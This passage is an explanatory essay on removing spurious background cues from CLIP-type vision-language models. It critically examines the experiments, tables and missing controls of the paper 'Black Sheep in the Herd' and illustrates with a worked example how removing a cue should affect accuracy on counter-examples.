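# Removing spurious cues from vision-language models: what accuracy on counter-examples can show

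## The models, the cues and the question

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together. The best-known type follows CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that classifies a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions. These models can name the object in a wide range of photographs, but they may rely partly on things outside the object. For example, polar bears mostly appear against snow, so snow is decent evidence for "polar bear", but a model that depends on it will tend to go wrong when the bear stands on bare rock. Researchers usually call this shortcut learning or reliance on a spurious correlation.

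Researchers can look for shortcuts with a removal ablation, in which they take away a cue, or the text that describes it, and compare accuracy before and after. In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) deleted words such as "trees" and "road" from the descriptions that accompany category names. One of their tests used photographs that lack the usual cues. The question is what a change in accuracy on these photographs can show about the model's use of the cue.

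### How a CLIP-type model classifies

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a photograph into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks using batches of N images, each paired with its own text. It raises the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. After training on 400 million image-text pairs, the vectors for a picture of a bicycle and the words "a photo of a bicycle" should be close together.

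Classification reuses this closeness. The user writes one description for each category, often with the template "A photo of a {label}.", and the model picks the description that best matches the image. The probability that image *x* belongs to category *y* is

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s(\phi_I(x),\phi_L(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(s(\phi_I(x),\phi_L(t_c))/\tau\big)}$$

where $\phi_I$ and $\phi_L$ are the image and text encoders, $t_c$ is the description of category *c*, $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of candidate categories. This is a softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a small lead in similarity counts.

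A background can change the answer by moving the image vector only slightly, because CLIP's training allowed the factor $1/\tau$ to grow as large as 100. At that setting, a description with similarity 0.30 is favoured over one with 0.27 by odds of $e^3$, about 20 to 1. The image vector summarises the whole photograph, with no separate entries for the object and its surroundings. Trees in the background raise the odds of "mountain bike" over a rival such as "racing bike" only if they increase the image's similarity to "mountain bike" more than its similarity to the rival.

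### Adapting the model with a few photographs

CLIP can sort images into a new list of categories without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. To improve its performance on a particular dataset, researchers adapt the model with a handful of labelled photographs per category (16 in the main experiments of Tian and colleagues). Retraining the whole network on so little data takes a lot of computation and can damage what it has already learned. Most methods therefore freeze both encoders and train a small number of added parameters.

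Prompt tuning changes the text input. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) explains the basic version, CoOp, before extending it. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with $M$ learnable vectors, so the description of category *i* becomes $\{v_1,\dots,v_M,c_i\}$, where $c_i$ stands for the class name. Training adjusts the vectors to make the correct labels more probable on the labelled photographs. All categories share the same vectors, so a user can later add a new class name after them.

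An adapter leaves the prompt alone and adds a small network after an encoder. In the version that Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, proposed, two linear layers transform the image vector *f* into $A(f)$, and the model then uses the blend

$$f^{*}=\alpha A(f)+(1-\alpha)f$$

With $\alpha=0$, the model is the original CLIP. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to what the adapter has learned. In both approaches, what the added component learns depends on the training photographs. If nearly every mountain bike in them has trees behind it, the component can learn to use trees as a cue for mountain bikes.

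### Why methods add attributes, and which ones are spurious

An attribute is a short description of a visible feature, such as "wheels", that a method adds to a class name. Menon and Vondrick (2022) argued in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* that using the class name alone leaves out much of what language can convey about appearance. They asked the language model GPT-3 for features that distinguish each category, then scored each category by how well the image matched its features on average. For example, an image scores higher as a tiger if it matches "stripes" and "claws". Their method needs no training.

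Few-shot methods took up the idea partly because tuned prompts tend to fit the categories they were tuned on and do worse on others. Low-level attributes may carry over to new categories when class names do not. For example, "wheels" applies to many vehicles outside the training set. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *ArGue*, had a language model write the attributes, placed each one after the learnable vectors and the class name, and combined the resulting matches for each category. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Guided Prompt Learning for Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, started from a fixed vocabulary of 2,000 terms for colours, materials, shapes and similar properties, and used CLIP to match them to the training photographs. A method's attribute pool is the set of attributes it holds for all its categories. The pool contains only text and enters the classification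 formula through the descriptions $t_c$.

Some of that text describes an object's surroundings. A language model's description of a mountain bike listed wheels, handle and basket, but also trees and road. Tian and colleagues sort such features using a distinction from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). A core feature, such as wheels, is always part of the object, while a spurious one, such as trees or road, is likely to occur alongside the object without being part of it. The basket also counts as core, although many mountain bikes have none, so "always" is applied loosely. The ArGue paper had argued that a language model given only class names would avoid the shortcuts present in images, but the mountain-bike list suggests otherwise. The trees and road presumably appear because people who write about mountain bikes also write about where they ride them.

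Calling trees a "spurious" cue for bicycles describes how the two are related; a particular model may or may not use trees to recognise a bicycle. The term suits objects better than scenes, because trees are much of what a category name like "forest path" means. The cue is the trees in a photograph, not the word "trees" in an attribute pool.

### Two kinds of test

Papers on adaptation usually report base-to-new generalisation, a protocol from Zhou and colleagues that recent work such as *PPOM* (2026) still treats as standard. Researchers split a dataset's categories into two halves, adapt the model on the "base" half only, and measure accuracy on each half separately. The "new" categories are new only to the adaptation, since the 400 million web images used to train CLIP may well include them.

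A single figure often sums up the two accuracies, their harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{2\,A_{\text{base}}\,A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{base}}+A_{\text{new}}}$$

The harmonic mean of base and new accuracy lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does, so a method cannot score high through base accuracy alone. Averaged over 11 datasets, CoOp reached 82.69% on base categories and 63.22% on new ones, for a harmonic mean of 71.66%. Unadapted CLIP reached 69.34% and 74.22%, for a harmonic mean of 71.70%, so by this measure the adaptation gained nothing. The base and new categories also need not be equally hard, since CLIP had not trained on either group in particular and still scored about five points lower on the base categories.

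A counter group varies the photographs instead of the categories. It consists of test images in which the usual cue is missing or replaced by something unusual, though the exact definition differs between studies. Tian and colleagues built theirs from the ordinary test photographs of each category by discarding those with high semantic similarity to the spurious attributes they had identified. CounterAnimal, a collection of animal photographs, contrasts common surroundings with less common ones. The two kinds of test can also be combined, with one counter group for the base categories and another for the new ones.

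### What "removal" can mean

To remove a cue, a researcher can intervene in the text, in the training images or in the test images.

Deleting a text attribute means, for example, removing "trees" from the mountain bike's entry in the pool. This changes the description, and therefore the text vector that the model compares with each image. It does not change the photographs, including those used to train the learnable vectors or the adapter. Tian and colleagues write that deletion keeps spurious attributes out of the language side but "cannot stop the model from learning spurious features".

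Changing the training images directly affects what the model learns. A researcher might mask the trees, swap in other backgrounds, or add pictures that weaken the link between trees and bicycles. The second method in *Black Sheep in the Herd* takes this approach by training the model to distinguish the category from separate pictures of its cues.

Choosing or editing test images changes what the model has to classify but leaves the model unchanged. Choosing takes little work and keeps the photographs natural, but photographs of mountain bikes without trees may differ from the others in other ways. More of them may be taken indoors, cropped close or shot from an odd angle. Editing keeps the bicycle the same, but the edit itself may disturb the model. Singla and Feizi edited images by adding noise to the regions that held a core or a spurious feature, then compared the losses in accuracy.

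The central experiment in *Black Sheep in the Herd* deleted text attributes from a word list. The counter-group test used a selected subset of the test photographs, without editing out objects such as trees. The paper describes this subset as the part of the test set "where spurious attributes are removed", so it uses "removed" for both deleting words and selecting pictures.

### Three claims that need different evidence

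Suppose that accuracy on images of mountain bikes without trees goes up after someone deletes "trees" and "road" from the pool. Concluding that the model had been relying on the trees and has now stopped combines three separate claims.

The most modest claim is that removal raises accuracy on counter-examples. To test it, a researcher adapts the model once with the full attribute list and once with the spurious attributes deleted, keeps everything else equal, and compares the two versions on the same counter group. The difference has to exceed what a new random start or a new draw of training photographs would produce. Attributing the gain to the deletion of *spurious* attributes also requires a matched control, such as deleting the same number of core attributes, because a shorter list alone might explain the gain.

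The claim that the model relied on the cue is causal. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper from outside vision, defines this reliance formally. Let $h(z)$ be a model's output and $\bar h(z_{\text{core}})$ the average of that output over the values the spurious feature can take while the core features stay fixed. The model relies on the spurious feature if the two differ with positive probability. In the example, removing the trees must change the model's answer, or at least its score, for the same bicycle.

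A low score on the counter group does not meet that standard, because the group contains different pictures of different bicycles. The project page for *Black Sheep in the Herd* presents the counter group as a way "to directly measure reliance on spurious cues", but what the group directly measures is accuracy without the cue.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, show what a measurement of reliance can look like for models that answer yes/no questions about images. They define it as

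$$R=\Pr[\text{wrong}\mid\text{misleading edit}]-\Pr[\text{wrong}\mid\text{control edit}]$$

One way to test a model's reliance on scene context is to erase an object from an image, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask whether the object is there. The control is the same question about an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited image. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets both questions wrong, so its measured reliance on context is zero, as it should be. For a CLIP-type classifier, the equivalent would be to paint out the trees behind a bicycle and compare the effect with that of painting out an irrelevant patch of the same size.

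The strongest claim is that removing the cue ended the model's reliance on it. Supporting this claim requires measuring reliance in the same way before and after the removal, and the second result must be no larger than the control alone would produce. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a study of decisions by language models, formally defines the condition as the answer staying the same under every valid change to the irrelevant features. It measures the flip rate, the share of inputs for which the answer changes. Even harmless edits flip some answers, so the study estimated a baseline of about 5% from 300 pairs of texts that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. If reliance falls but stays above such a baseline, it has not ended. The condition also covers every irrelevant feature, so a model that stopped using trees but still used the road would not meet it.

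Accuracy on counter-examples can rise even if the model relies on the spurious cue as much as before. When "trees" is removed from the description of a bicycle, "wheels" and "handle" make up more of what remains. The model may then match bicycles better in every kind of photograph, while any trees present still shift its answer as much as they did before. A model can also show low reliance without being accurate. A classifier that gives the same answer to every photograph has a flip rate of zero but is useless, so a measurement of reliance needs to be reported with an accuracy figure.

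## Removing spurious attributes from the text descriptions

Tian and colleagues tested deleting spurious attributes on two methods. CPL, by Zhang and colleagues, takes its attributes from a fixed vocabulary, while ArGue, an earlier method by Tian and colleagues, uses a language model to write them. CPL can still pick words like "trees", because it matches its vocabulary to training photographs, which may show mountain bikes near trees.

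The experiment used four datasets: FGVCAircraft (models of aircraft), SUN397 (scenes), Flowers102 (kinds of flower) and DTD (textures such as "striped" or "bubbly"). The researchers compared base-to-new generalisation before and after deleting the spurious attributes from the pool, using 16 photographs per category. Each accuracy is an average over three runs with different initialisations.

### What the authors deleted

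To decide which attributes were spurious, the authors took five random training photographs of each category and produced heatmaps showing the regions that contribute most to the model's match. They also consulted Wikipedia and ChatGPT. They then judged whether each attribute belonged to the main object rather than to something separate in the background, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". They deleted only the attributes marked "no", so doubtful ones stayed in. The procedure is a simplified version of Singla and Feizi's, without the crowd workers.

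The deletions removed few attributes, on average 5.72% of CPL's pool and 6.06% of ArGue's. The share was below 7% on every dataset.

It is easy to judge that trees are a spurious attribute of mountain bikes. The judgement is harder for DTD, where a photograph of "striped" may show nothing but stripes, and for SUN397, where the surroundings are the category. The paper's worked examples are all objects, such as fireboats and park benches, so readers cannot tell what it treats as background in a texture. This matters because the largest single gain came from DTD.

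Tian and colleagues are also unclear about how they handled new categories, whose descriptions are needed at test time and may contain spurious attributes too. They write in one place that the five photographs came from the "shots", which the base-to-new protocol provides only for base categories, and in another that the photographs came from the training set. If they cleaned only the base categories' descriptions, any gain on new categories must come from what the model learned during adaptation. If they also cleaned the new categories' descriptions, some of that gain may come from better text at test time.

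### Accuracy before and after

On the whole test set, deleting the spurious attributes raised average accuracy on new categories from 65.30% to 67.66% for CPL and from 66.07% to 67.69% for ArGue. Accuracy on base categories rose by only 0.39 points for CPL and 0.32 for ArGue.

The changes were larger on the counter group, the test photographs selected to lack the usual cues. Accuracy on new categories there rose from 45.86% to 53.54% for CPL and from 44.70% to 52.38% for ArGue, a gain of 7.68 points each. On base categories, it rose from 59.66% to 61.71% for CPL and from 58.87% to 61.75% for ArGue. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after deletion for each dataset.

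| Method and dataset | Share of pool deleted | Whole test set, base | Whole test set, new | Counter group, base | Counter group, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL, FGVCAircraft | 5.43% | 42.27 → 42.62 | 38.85 → 41.33 | 29.25 → 32.42 | 24.80 → 31.34 |
| CPL, SUN397 | 6.61% | 81.88 → 82.14 | 79.65 → 82.36 | 63.47 → 64.81 | 54.74 → 60.35 |
| CPL, Flowers102 | 5.71% | 98.07 → 98.35 | 80.43 → 82.16 | 76.98 → 78.35 | 60.77 → 69.80 |
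| CPL, DTD | 5.13% | 80.92 → 81.62 | 62.27 → 64.77 | 68.93 → 71.26 | 43.14 → 52.65 |
| **CPL, average** | 5.72% | 75.79 → 76.18 | 65.30 → 67.66 | 59.66 → 61.71 | 45.86 → 53.54 |
| ArGue, FGVCAircraft | 5.13% | 41.29 → 41.55 | 38.80 → 41.60 | 27.24 → 30.71 | 21.92 → 29.20 |
| ArGue, SUN397 | 6.45% | 81.89 → 82.33 | 80.48 → 81.94 | 65.23 → 67.90 | 57.44 → 63.68 |
| ArGue, Flowers102 | 6.69% | 98.62 → 98.73 | 77.96 → 78.75 | 72.26 → 74.68 | 59.32 → 66.45 |
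| ArGue, DTD | 5.97% | 80.33 → 80.79 | 67.03 → 68.47 | 70.77 → 73.70 | 40.12 → 50.19 |
| **ArGue, average** | 6.06% | 75.53 → 75.85 | 66.07 → 67.69 | 58.87 → 61.75 | 44.70 → 52.38 |

Accuracy rose in all 32 comparisons in the dataset rows. The comparisons are not independent, since the counter group is part of the whole test set and the two methods share the same photographs, but random variation between runs would be unlikely to produce such a uniform result. The smallest gains, such as 0.11 points for ArGue on the base categories of Flowers102, mean little individually.

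The largest gain is 10.07 points, for ArGue on the new categories of DTD, and CPL gained 9.51 points on DTD. The accompanying text gives the improvement on unseen categories as "up to 9%", which is slightly too low.

Deleting the spurious attributes narrowed the gap, but accuracy was still lower on the counter group than on the whole test set. On new categories, the gap fell from 19.4 to 14.1 points for CPL and from 21.4 to 15.3 points for ArGue.

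These results support the most modest claim, that accuracy on counter-examples rises after the deletion. They are more informative than a gain on the whole test set alone, because an explanation has to account for why the gain is larger on photographs without the cue. It is harder to establish whether the deletion helped *because* the attributes were spurious.

### Asking the language model to ignore the background

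It would take less work to ask the language model for better attributes from the start. Tian and colleagues tried this in a variant they call ArGue\*, which adds an instruction to the model's prompt. In three versions of the instruction, they told the model to focus only on the object itself, to describe nothing else, or to imagine being an expert on the object. They placed each version at either the beginning or the end of the prompt and averaged the results over the six combinations.

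The instructions had little effect. The spurious share of the pool fell from 6.06% to 5.76%. Accuracy on new categories rose from 66.07% to 66.33% on the whole test set and from 44.70% to 45.95% on the counter group. The reported figures are averages, so one of the six prompts may have worked noticeably better than the others.

For base categories in the counter group, the printed ArGue\* average is 61.27%, but the four dataset figures (27.92, 65.99, 72.87 and 71.29) average 59.52%. Manual deletion raised accuracy from 58.87% to 61.75%, a gain of 2.88 points. Adding a sentence to the prompt instead gained 0.65 points by the corrected average, not the 2.40 points implied by the printed one.

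ArGue\* removed about 5% of the spurious share and produced about 16% of the gain on new categories, in both the whole test set and the counter group. But changing the language model's prompt also changes the core attributes it lists, so part of this small gain could come from better descriptions of the objects rather than from removing spurious attributes.

### Finding the attributes automatically

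Judging every attribute by hand takes too long for large datasets. It also does not measure how strongly an attribute is associated with a category, so annotators may delete one that appeared in the photographs only by chance. Spurious Attribute Probing (SAP) therefore replaces the human judgement with two automatic steps.

In the first step, the researchers showed a multimodal language model (GPT-4V in the main experiments) training photographs of a category and asked it three questions: what visual cues are present, whether the listed objects are part of the category, and what the category's object looks like in detail. The first two answers together gave the non-core attributes, and the third gave the core ones. For a mountain bike, the non-core attributes might include trees and a road, and the core ones might include wheels and handlebars. The researchers used several wordings of each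 question, discarded badly formatted answers, and kept only one of any pair of near-duplicates such as "ice surface" and "glacier".

The second step is meant to separate regular companions from coincidences. It uses a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that sees an image only as a list of similarity scores, one for each attribute in the pool. A linear layer learns a weight $W_{cj}$ for how much the score of attribute *j* counts towards category *c*. SAP then labels a non-core attribute as spurious if its weight is high enough:

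$$\mathcal{A}_c^{-}=\{a_j\in\widetilde{\mathcal{A}}_c^{-}\mid W_{cj}\ge\gamma_c\},\qquad \gamma_c=\min_{a_k\in\mathcal{A}_c^{+}}W_{ck}$$

Here $\widetilde{\mathcal{A}}_c^{-}$ is the set of non-core attributes for the category and $\mathcal{A}_c^{+}$ the set of core ones. The threshold $\gamma_c$ differs by category because weights vary a lot between categories. On their project page, Tian and colleagues define it as the minimum weight among the core attributes, so a single uninformative core attribute can make the threshold low enough that nearly every non-core attribute counts as spurious. For example, if the core attributes of a mountain bike have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, a non-core attribute with a weight of 0.15 counts as spurious, although two of the three core attributes have far higher weights.

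For mountain bikes, SAP identified trees, road, mountain and swamp. For apple pie, it identified fork, plates, tablecloth and "dining car". Swamps and dining cars seem more likely to have appeared by chance in a few photographs than to appear regularly with these objects, and a classifier with 16 photographs per category may give weight to such coincidences.

Tian and colleagues applied SAP to CPL, ArGue and a third attribute-based method, MAP, on 11 datasets. Accuracy on new categories rose in all 33 comparisons, by 0.18 to 3.45 points. The average across datasets rose from 78.03% to 79.56% for CPL, from 78.74% to 79.45% for ArGue and from 75.76% to 76.91% for MAP. Accuracy on base categories rose by about 0.3 points.

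On the four datasets from the manual experiment, SAP did as well as the authors' judgement for CPL (67.69% against 67.66% on new categories) and somewhat worse for ArGue (67.14% against 67.69%). Nearly all the shortfall came from FGVCAircraft.

SAP's gains are weaker evidence than the manual results about the effect of deleting spurious attributes. The paper describes SAP both as a filter for an existing pool of attributes and as a way to create a new pool. If the methods received the core attributes that GPT-4V generated from the training photographs, they gained new information about the objects as well as losing words about the background. ArGue's language model had been given only category names. A comparison with and without the spurious attributes, keeping GPT-4V's core attributes fixed, would separate the two effects.

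In a further test, the researchers adapted CPL on ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 categories, and deleted the spurious attributes of one category at a time. They measured accuracy for that category on four ImageNet variants, which include newly collected photographs, sketches, and photographs that classifiers often mislabel. For mountain bikes, accuracy rose from 76.31% to 82.78% when the researchers chose which attributes to delete, and to 85.81% when SAP chose them. Accuracy also rose for laptops, freight trucks and apple pies, and it was higher with SAP than with manual selection for all four categories.

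These gains don't show what happened to the other 999 categories. Changing one category's description affects its score for every image, including images of other things. If the new text for "mountain bike" happens to match photographs in general a little better, the model will answer "mountain bike" more often, which raises accuracy on mountain bikes but also mislabels some racing bikes and motorcycles. To rule this out, the researchers would have to report how often the model wrongly answered "mountain bike" before and after the deletion, or its accuracy across all categories.

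SAP also needs photographs from the dataset at hand. As the paper points out, vehicles may appear on highways in one dataset and in parking lots in another, so a list of spurious attributes from the first may not suit the second. Core attributes such as wheels should carry over more easily.

### Without training, deletion lowers accuracy

In an appendix, Tian and colleagues report the opposite result for two methods that use descriptions without any training. One, which they call DCLIP, is Menon and Vondrick's method of scoring a category by its GPT-3 features. The other, CuPL, also uses text from a language model. Deleting spurious attributes lowered DCLIP's average accuracy over seven datasets from 66.58% to 65.83% and CuPL's from 67.69% to 66.79%. Plain CLIP, with no attributes, averaged 65.42%.

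The paper's prose and table give different averages for the same comparison. In the prose, plain CLIP averages 62.07%, DCLIP averages 63.23% before the deletion and 62.49% after it, and CuPL averages 64.34% before and 63.45% after. The averages in the table agree with its individual entries. The prose figures are all about 3.35 points lower than the table's, so the size of the drop is practically the same in both.

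Accuracy fell in all 14 comparisons, by between 0.24 and 1.29 points. These drops are small but as uniform as the gains in the trained experiment. On DTD, the only dataset in both experiments, deletion lowered accuracy by 0.46 points for DCLIP and 1.26 for CuPL, but in the trained experiment it raised accuracy on the new categories by 2.50 points for CPL and 1.44 for ArGue.

The authors' first conclusion is that spurious attributes also dominate zero-shot recognition, and that the model nearly ignores the other attributes. This is at least plausible for DCLIP, which lost about two-thirds of its advantage over plain CLIP when the spurious attributes were deleted. But CuPL kept about 60% of its advantage, so its remaining text must have helped. Neither comparison shows how much accuracy the methods would have lost if an equal number of core attributes had been deleted instead.

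Their second conclusion is that spurious attributes "improve zero-shot performance on natural datasets by scaling up the model's inherent bias". CLIP has learned from web images to associate mountain bikes with trees. Adding "trees" to the description strengthens that association, and since many photographs of mountain bikes contain trees, the model classifies more of them correctly. On this view, the attribute is a useful shortcut that fails only when the photograph has no trees.

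The explanation fits the zero-shot figures, but it fits the trained ones only with an extra assumption. The trained experiment also used ordinary photographs. According to another table, between 43% and 64% of the images in its four datasets contain at least one spurious attribute that SAP had identified. If words like "trees" help on such images, deleting them should have lowered accuracy on the whole test set, at least for base categories, where the adapted model had seen the usual surroundings. Instead, that accuracy rose for both methods on every dataset, in both halves.

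Training must therefore matter in some way, unless the difference comes from the choice of datasets and attribute pools. The attributes may affect what the shared parameters learn. If the text for "mountain bike" already includes "trees", adaptation may tune those parameters to make better use of backgrounds, and this tuning may transfer badly to new categories with different surroundings. That would explain why the new categories gained more than the base ones. It would not by itself explain why the base categories gained at all, but their gain on the whole test set was so small that it may not need much explanation.

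Testing this idea would require changing the training text and the test text separately. The researchers could train with the full pool and delete the attributes only at test time, or train with the cleaned pool and restore the attributes at test time. If the benefit comes from training, the second setup should keep most of it. The published comparison covers only results before and after the attributes were removed, so it cannot distinguish the two effects.

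The appendix also lacks a zero-shot result for the counter group. If spurious attributes work by reinforcing a shortcut, deleting them should lower accuracy on ordinary photographs and raise it on photographs without the cue, even without training. The closest published result is for ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that fool classifiers. Deletion lowered accuracy there too, from 49.88% to 49.30% for DCLIP and from 50.14% to 49.28% for CuPL. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because photographs can fool a classifier for many reasons and may still show the usual surroundings.

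### Controls missing from the experiment

The authors judged the attributes themselves, knowing the experiment's purpose and expecting deletion to help, and they report no measure of how often two judges agreed. They also used heatmaps, which show how a model responds to the photographs. If an attribute's heatmap falls on the background, the attribute may be spurious, or the model may be bad at locating it. Deleting attributes that the model locates badly could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Independent judges who saw only the photographs and the attribute list would avoid both problems.

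The study also had no matched control, such as deleting an equal number of core or randomly chosen attributes from the same categories. An ablation in the original ArGue paper gives a rough idea of how much the length of the list matters. Tian and colleagues found that adding attributes to the baseline raised average accuracy by 7.64 points, and that keeping only 20% of the pool raised it by another 0.34. Discarding 80% of the attributes thus raised accuracy less than the later deletion of about 6%, which suggests that a shorter list alone would not produce a gain of 1.62 points. But the two averages may cover different datasets, and Tian and colleagues chose the 20% deliberately, so the ablation can't replace a matched control.

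The same ablation may also have replaced attributes as well as deleting them. After the selection step, ArGue adds only one or two attribute prompts to the baseline. If the deletion experiment kept that step, removing "trees" from the pool could make room for "wheels" in a very short description, changing the text much more than "6% of the pool" suggests. Deleting random attributes would help control for this too, because it would trigger the same kind of replacement. Other researchers have used random words as controls to address the related question of whether the meaning of attributes matters at all.

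The most basic figure missing for the counter group is its size. The authors give neither the number of photographs in each dataset nor the number left in each category. The share of images with spurious attributes hints at the group's size, but the authors do not state that the group consists of the remaining images. Some categories may have lost nearly all their photographs, in which case the average would depend mostly on categories that rarely have the cue.

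The paper gives no intervals, and without the size of the test set, readers can't work out how precise the accuracies are. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* photographs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near 50%, a 95% interval is about ±7 points for 200 photographs and ±2 points for 2,000. A comparison of two models on the same photographs can be more precise, since only the photographs on which their answers differ affect the result. The paper could have reported how many photographs went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Averaging over three initialisations reduces the noise from training but not the noise from a small test set.

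Finally, the paper selects the counter group by "semantic similarity" but doesn't name the model that computed it or give the cut-off. If the model was CLIP, the selection and the classification used closely related scores. A photograph would enter the group because its image vector is far from the text vector for "trees", and for the same reason it would tend to match a description that includes "trees" poorly. Deleting the word would then raise the score of the correct category partly because of how the photographs were selected. The group could also include photographs with plainly visible trees that CLIP failed to detect. Human labels for the presence of each cue, or at least scores from an unrelated model, would make the selection independent of the classifier under test.

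## What removal should do to each group, and what the published figures imply

The gains that Tian and colleagues measured are easier to interpret if we know how removing a cue would affect a classifier that certainly uses it. A small example shows that the effect depends on whether the cue in a photograph agrees with the correct category, conflicts with it or is missing. The published averages limit how accuracy could have changed in each group.

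### A classifier that uses both the bicycle and the background

As a hypothetical example, a classifier separates photographs of mountain bikes from photographs of racing bikes, with equal numbers of each. The shape of the bicycle points to the right class in 80% of the photographs. The background, either trees or a city street, points to the right class in 90% of them. Within each class, whether the shape is misleading is independent of whether the background is misleading.

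An ideal classifier combines the two by multiplying their odds. If the shape suggests a mountain bike but the background is a street, the odds that the picture shows a mountain bike are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}=\frac{4}{9}$$

so "racing bike" is the better answer. The background wins every such disagreement, which means that the classifier simply follows the background. It gets every photograph right where the background agrees with the class and every photograph wrong where the two conflict, for 90% overall. Without the background it has only the shape, and it scores 80% in both groups.

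Removal therefore lowers accuracy by 20 points on the ordinary photographs, raises it by 80 points on the counter-examples and lowers it by 10 points overall. The original classifier made the best possible use of its evidence, so its score of 0% on the counter-examples was not a sign of bad training. The result depends on how good the other evidence is. If the shape were right 95% of the time, its odds of 19 to 1 would outweigh the background's 9 to 1, and removing the background would change no answers, even though the background is strongly correlated with the class.

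In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, accuracy on the whole test set rose. This can also happen in the example if the cue is less reliable in the test photographs than in the training ones. Suppose the classifier learned to follow the background because it agreed with the class in all of the few training photographs, but it agrees in only 70% of the test photographs. Removal then raises overall accuracy from 70% to 80%, even though accuracy falls from 100% to 80% on the photographs with an agreeing background, which make up most of the test set.

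### Missing cues and conflicting cues

Some photographs show neither trees nor a street, for example a bicycle in front of a white wall. If white walls are equally common in both classes, they carry no information about the class. The ideal classifier can then use only the shape, so it scores 80% both before and after the background is removed.

| Background in the photograph | Accuracy with shape and background | Accuracy with shape only |
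|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the class | 100% | 80% |
| Conflicts with the class | 0% | 80% |
| Missing, with no information in its absence | 80% | 80% |

A counter group where the cue is missing tests something different from one where the cue conflicts with the correct label. A model can do poorly on the conflicting group because it follows the cue. If the cue is missing, there is nothing misleading to follow, so poor accuracy may only mean that the remaining evidence is weak.

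A missing cue can work just like a conflicting one when its absence is informative. If trees stand behind 90% of mountain bikes and 10% of racing bikes, a photograph without trees probably shows a racing bike, so the missing trees are evidence against a mountain bike. How informative the absence is depends on the other categories.

The counter group in *Black Sheep in the Herd* consists of photographs that lack their own category's usual cue. Some may contain a rival category's usual cue, but the selection did not require it.

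This makes the result for FGVCAircraft puzzling. Tian and colleagues give sky and clouds as typical spurious attributes of an airliner, but sky appears behind nearly every kind of aircraft, so its presence or absence can't do much to separate a Boeing 737-700 from a 737-800. There could be subtler cues, since some airlines fly more often to certain airports, as Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, the paper that introduced the dataset. They reduced this problem by choosing, for each variant, photographs that differed in photographer, time, airline and airport. With such backgrounds, an ideal classifier should gain almost nothing from removal. Yet deleting the spurious attributes raised counter-group accuracy on new aircraft categories by 6.54 points for CPL and 7.28 for ArGue. The adapted models may have learned accidental associations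 from their few training photographs, or the deletion may have improved the descriptions in ways largely unrelated to backgrounds.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of counter-example in one experiment. They laid a faint texture over every image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They assigned each class its own texture and controlled how often training images carried the texture of their own class. They then trained a simple classifier on fixed image features, which were either raw pixels or features from one of six pretrained networks, including an open version of CLIP. The conflict test used the texture of a wrong class, and the suppressed test removed the texture. The table gives averages over the seven kinds of features and three runs.

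| Texture matches class in training | Accuracy, texture conflicts | Accuracy, texture removed | Answers that follow the conflicting texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 65.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 66.1% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 65.7% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 62.7% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 35.6% | 85.5% |

As the match rate rose from 10% to 50%, accuracy on conflicting images fell by 6.1 points, and the share of answers that followed the texture nearly quadrupled. Accuracy without the texture barely changed, so testing only on images without it would have missed this growing dependence. But when the texture was perfectly reliable, accuracy fell sharply on both tests, presumably because the classifier could fit the training data without learning much about the objects. Testing without the cue can therefore reveal a strong shortcut, but it is less sensitive to a moderate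 one.

The last column has no equivalent for missing cues. When a texture conflicts with the object, researchers can count how many wrong answers are the texture's class. But if a model misclassifies a photograph of a mountain bike without trees, they can't tell from its answer whether the missing trees caused the error.

Researchers disagree about how to test a model's reliance on shape and texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues for weakening one feature at a time, because a model can rely heavily on a feature in ordinary images even if it follows another feature when the two conflict. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) accept this distinction but add that the drop in accuracy also depends on how much information about the category the edit destroyed. They compared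 blurring, which weakens texture, with distortion, which disrupts shape, at settings that made the categories about equally hard to separate. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, contrary to the earlier conclusion that such networks depend more on shape. Accuracy on a counter group has the same problem, because its photographs may contain less usable evidence of any kind.

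### When the cue adds no information

In the bicycle example, removal lowered overall accuracy because the background carried information that the shape did not. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that removal can lower accuracy even when the cue adds no information.

Khani and Liang analysed linear regression without noise. The core features $z$ fully determine the target, $y=\theta^{*\top}z$. The spurious feature is another linear combination of them, $s=\beta^{*\top}z$, so it adds no information once $z$ is known. The "full" model uses $z$ and $s$, and the "core" model uses only $z$. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Both models use the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, a rule taken from research on which solution gradient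 descent, the standard way to train neural networks, reaches.

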